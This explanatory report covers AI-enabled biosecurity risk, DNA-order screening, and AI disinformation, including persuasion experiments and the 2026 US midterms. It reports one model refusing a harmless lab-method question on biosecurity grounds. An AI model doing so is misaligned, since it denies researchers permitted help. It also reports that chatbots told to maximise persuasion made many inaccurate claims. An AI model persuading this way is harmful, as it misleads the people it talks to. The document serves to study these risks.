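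Besides chatbots, AI models trained on genetic sequences could help someone design a new weapon. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked (Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*). These viruses do not infect people. But models of this kind can be quite small, so the safeguards that a few large companies put on their chatbots do not cover them.

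The safeguards also hinder ordinary research. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), two scientists asked several models about a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered. A specialist scored two of their answers at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. The test used one harmless question, so it doesn't show how those models respond to dangerous ones.

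### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The 0.4% estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's study depends on safeguards that are not yet fully in place. The experts had to assume that the most capable models were closed and hard to trick into giving forbidden answers, and that all major economies required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Companies have since released capable open-weight models, which makes screening more important because a supplier can stop a suspicious order whichever model the customer used.

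Suppliers screen an order by comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is and why they want it. Screening works best if every supplier does it, because a customer turned away by one can try another. In September 2026, Gounder pointed out gaps in screening and in the US rules on risky research. Two months later the US government imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a report in the journal *Science* cited by Homeland Security Newswire. The forecasters assumed compulsory screening in all the major economies, a condition that even strict American rules would not meet.

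Screening also can't do much about a scientist with a legitimate reason to order dangerous sequences, and the five users in Anthropic's report were scientists. RAND researchers therefore want several layers of defence, including limits on who can use the most capable models, ways to detect misuse, and better preparation for an outbreak. Steph Guerra, who leads this work, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that the aim is to reduce the risk without losing the medical benefits.

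Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent defences each stopped 80% of attempts, fewer than 1% would get past all three. The second and third would add very little if an expert who could get past the first could get past the others just as easily.

The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on the benefits and the dangers. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so the companies could pay for most of the research into whether their own models are safe.

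## Disinformation, in persuasion experiments and in elections

Disinformation means falsehoods that someone spreads on purpose. The word covers four dangers, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

- AI makes false text, pictures and video cheaper to produce.
- AI may be better than people at changing minds.
- AI can run large numbers of accounts that spread a message.
- Convincing fakes may lead people to distrust genuine recordings and news.

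### Cheaper production

Cheaper production is the easiest of the four to observe. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, put spending on AI-generated ads at about $50,000 in 2024. For the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, it found over $187 million in spending on close to 300 ads, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Campaigns and their supporters paid this money, more than $600,000 per ad, to promote the ads, so reaching an audience is still expensive even though an ad may cost almost nothing to make.

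The $187 million isn't a measure of disinformation either, because it includes obvious satire and ads that use candidates' real words. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a Republican ad in which a computer-generated James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, recites posts he had written years earlier. The total also includes ads that showed candidates making remarks they never made.

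A covert Russian propaganda site published more articles on more topics after adopting AI, and readers found them as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones, according to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. That result doesn't show how many people would come across the articles.

### Persuasion in experiments

Chatbots can shift political opinions, at least among people who agree to talk to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Agreement moved 8.3 points further than in a control group when the researchers told the models only to be as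 persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points further when they told the models to focus on facts and evidence.

Talking to the model GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after initial training. The researchers also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies from a small open model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the best model, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive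 are a poor guide to when AI will become persuasive.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when they told it to rely on facts and evidence. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points. With those methods, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The number of false claims per conversation therefore rose from about one to between six and seven.

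The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts seems simply to get more of them wrong.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted participants' opinions on British policy, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

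| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had another eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, including a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost.

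AI beat the debaters by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Text messages and social media replies are too short for 37 claims, so in those formats AI would probably be about as persuasive as a very good debater, though far cheaper to employ.

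Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied. If people don't penalise false claims, accuracy depends on whoever builds and instructs the chatbot.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so AI was a little over three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimated difference of about 15 pence is more precise, with a 95% interval of 11 to 18 pence.

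Most of the effect on opinions had worn off five to ten months after the conversations. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign that reached people in the week before a vote would lose much less of its effect.

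Some other experiments found no advantage for AI. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found chatbots about as persuasive as videos and campaign ads made by people. They used older models and told the chatbots to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability, as human canvassers learn to do. In the 2025 British study, a similar canvassing approach did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive, so these instructions may have made the chatbots less persuasive.

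### From a paid participant to a voter

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part, whereas a voter can ignore a political chatbot. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering $1 for a conversation. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad, only 73 wrote at least two messages. The number of people persuaded is roughly

people who see the ad × share who start talking × lasting effect

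If 130 million American adults saw an ad for a chatbot, 0.88% of them talked to it and the lasting effect was five percentage points, the chatbot would win over about 57,000 people, or one in every 2,300 who saw the ad. A chatbot twice as persuasive would still win over fewer than one in 1,000.

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video ads. Their assumptions favored the chatbots. They counted the full survey effect for chatbots, but for video ads they asked 12 specialists how much of the survey effect would persist in the real world and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would lower the cost of the ads to about $7 per persuaded voter, making them cheaper than chatbots.

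The low response matters less if people are already talking to a chatbot. In a survey of American voters, one in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election information in an AI search summary, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). If a fifth of those 130 million adults used a chatbot set up to persuade them, the same five-point effect would change 1.3 million minds.

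Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions, so this danger depends mainly on the companies that run them and the governments that regulate those companies. Campaigns are trying to influence chatbots' answers from outside the companies. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a platform that tracks what chatbots say about candidates and recommends ways to change it.

Text messages are another way around the problem. American campaigns already send billions of them each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Nobody seems to have published a trial measuring how many votes these conversations change.

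### Automated accounts and influence operations

Automated accounts can post without paying for an audience, but they still have to attract one. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, studied three China-linked groups of accounts active on X before the midterms. CNA reports that most of the attention the groups received came from within their own circles.

Another company, Alethea, reported that Doppelgänger, a long-running operation backed by the Russian state, was targeting the American, Israeli and upcoming French elections in early October 2026. It was using more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts and more than 1,000 bots to boost them. These figures measure effort rather than reach, since a bot that shares another bot's post adds to the count even if no voter sees it.

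Reports from AI developers have a similar limitation. OpenAI can see how people use its own models, but not how they use open-weight models on their own computers, so the most careful operators are the least likely to appear in such reports. In October, OpenAI described a covert campaign linked to Iran that had published about 100 articles under invented writers' names since July 2025. A single human writer could manage that pace of around seven a month, and most of the articles were about relations between the two countries rather than the midterms.

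### The elections of 2024 and 2026

In the 2024 American campaign, people used bots, AI-written text messages and fake images of candidates to spread false information. Adam Darrah, a former CIA analyst quoted in WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025), thought one of the main lessons was how much of it the public had spread unintentionally.

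Daniel Kokotajlo forecast in 2021 that AI propaganda would rise, but Astral Codex Ten noted that the rise had not appeared by spring 2025. Domestic political advertising made with AI grew enormously in 2026, so his forecast looks late rather than wrong when judged by the amount produced, but foreign operations appear to have stayed small.

The midterms passed without major disruption. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but the efforts seemed minimal, the expected surge around election day did not happen, and there was no sign that vote counts had been altered. More than 90% of the spending on AI ads supported Republicans, but the Democrats won by a landslide. Talarico won, and so did Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, after an AI video had shown him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

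Strategists told the American broadcaster NPR that AI-generated political ads had not made a memorable difference, partly because many were absurd, according to Alabama Public Radio's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One voter remembered thinking that an ad was clearly fake but could not remember what it was about.

The election result is weak evidence that the ads failed. Polls had already predicted a Democratic victory, and an ad can gain two points for a candidate who still loses by six. In Texas, supporters of Ken Paxton ran an AI ad that showed his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won that primary, but his win doesn't show that the ad helped him. Strategists and experts said in March that such ads appeared to be effective, but their impressions aren't much better evidence than election results.

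The midterm results count against the most alarming predictions. The side that bought nearly all the AI ads lost heavily, which would be hard to explain if those ads could reliably move voters by ten points, as chatbots move paid participants in experiments. An effect of one or two points would not be detectable in the results.

### Whether supply or demand sets the limit

According to *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, the bottleneck for disinformation has always been distribution. Sceptics argue that people could already produce false stories cheaply, that most went unnoticed, and that anyone who wanted one could find it. They add that a small supply can satisfy most of the demand, because the particular story matters less than the general narrative it supports. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues make a similar case in *Easy to Produce,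 Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect most people to go on consuming little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve. But they expect AI to help groups that previously lacked the staff to produce propaganda, and governments that can build their preferred narratives into the models.

One reply is that AI can persuade people individually, which is different from publishing a false article. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) that tailored persuasion used to be limited by the work of profiling and writing to each person, and by the lack of dialogue. Language models could remove both limits. The experiments support the claim about dialogue much better than the claim about profiling. But dialogue also demands the most attention from the audience. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted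 a median of 14 minutes, and fewer than one in 100 people who saw Chen and colleagues' ad wrote even two messages.

The other reply is that coordinated accounts can create their own demand by making an opinion look popular or by answering people directly. The Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen adds that operators can keep making small changes to a post until some versions get past the moderators. This is plausible, but most of the networks that researchers caught in 2026 failed because few real people saw their posts.

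Some fakes do reach huge audiences. AI videos of cats diving at the Olympics and rabbits on a trampoline have each had hundreds of millions of views, according to PBS's *AI content supercharges confusion and spreads misleading information, critics warn*. Political fakes can spread when a trusted source repeats them. After a Border Patrol agent shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, mainstream news media and at least one US lawmaker circulated an AI image of him kneeling with a gun to his head, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*.

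Supply can matter for rare successes like this one. Suppose each fake has a one in 10,000 chance of being shared by somebody prominent. A group that makes 100 fakes has about a 1% chance of at least one success, while a group that makes 100,000 should expect ten. The sceptics could answer that prominent people share a limited number of stories, so each success displaces another story that might have been just as false. They seem to be right about the typical fake, which almost nobody sees. Their argument is less reassuring about breaking news, when people badly want pictures and there are few genuine ones.

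### Trust in genuine material

Fakes can do harm even if nobody believes them, because they give people a reason to dismiss real evidence. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, considers the slow loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes. The Jewish Exponent editorial *When Seeing Isn't Believing* gives the example of a politician who dismisses genuine proof of misconduct as AI-generated.

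Greater suspicion does not always help voters. Suppose a voter sees 1,000 political clips, of which 50 are fake, and learns to reject half of the fakes but also rejects a tenth of the genuine clips. She avoids 25 fakes and disbelieves 95 genuine clips. Labels would help her more than suspicion, but only about a quarter of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified by October disclosed that they used AI. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, and some of those laws don't require a label.

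AI labels don't necessarily make a message less persuasive. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. Suspected bias may matter more. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, chatbots persuade people less when they seem to take a political side.

Most of the available figures on trust measure worry. A University of California San Diego survey, cited by Alabama Public Radio, found that about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Someone can worry that fakes fool other people and still trust what they see themselves. To show that AI is eroding trust, researchers would have to ask the same people about genuine recordings year after year and separate AI's effect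 from the other reasons Americans distrust politicians and the press.

### Why this danger is hard to date

It is hard to say when AI persuasion becomes dangerous, because it has no clear point of success like a model taking control of a test network or a novice producing a virus. Persuasive ability is also easy to measure wrongly. In 2024 OpenAI rated the political persuasion of its o1 model a medium risk, based mainly on how persuasive people judged its messages to be. Chen and colleagues object that such judgements rarely match how much a message changes opinions.

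The harm is even harder to measure, because it could consist of tiny changes in many people. An effect of half a percentage point could decide a close election. To detect it with the usual 80% probability, researchers would need to randomly assign about 157,000 voters to see the material and the same number not to see it. No campaign or foreign government will arrange that, and without random assignment, people who saw more AI propaganda will differ from others in other ways, such as how much time they spend online and what they already believe.

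Social media companies hold most of the data that could reduce the uncertainty, and Ahmed calls researchers' dependence on them "problematic". Private messaging apps are even harder to study. Some operations may be discovered only years later, and the people they targeted have little reason to publicise them.
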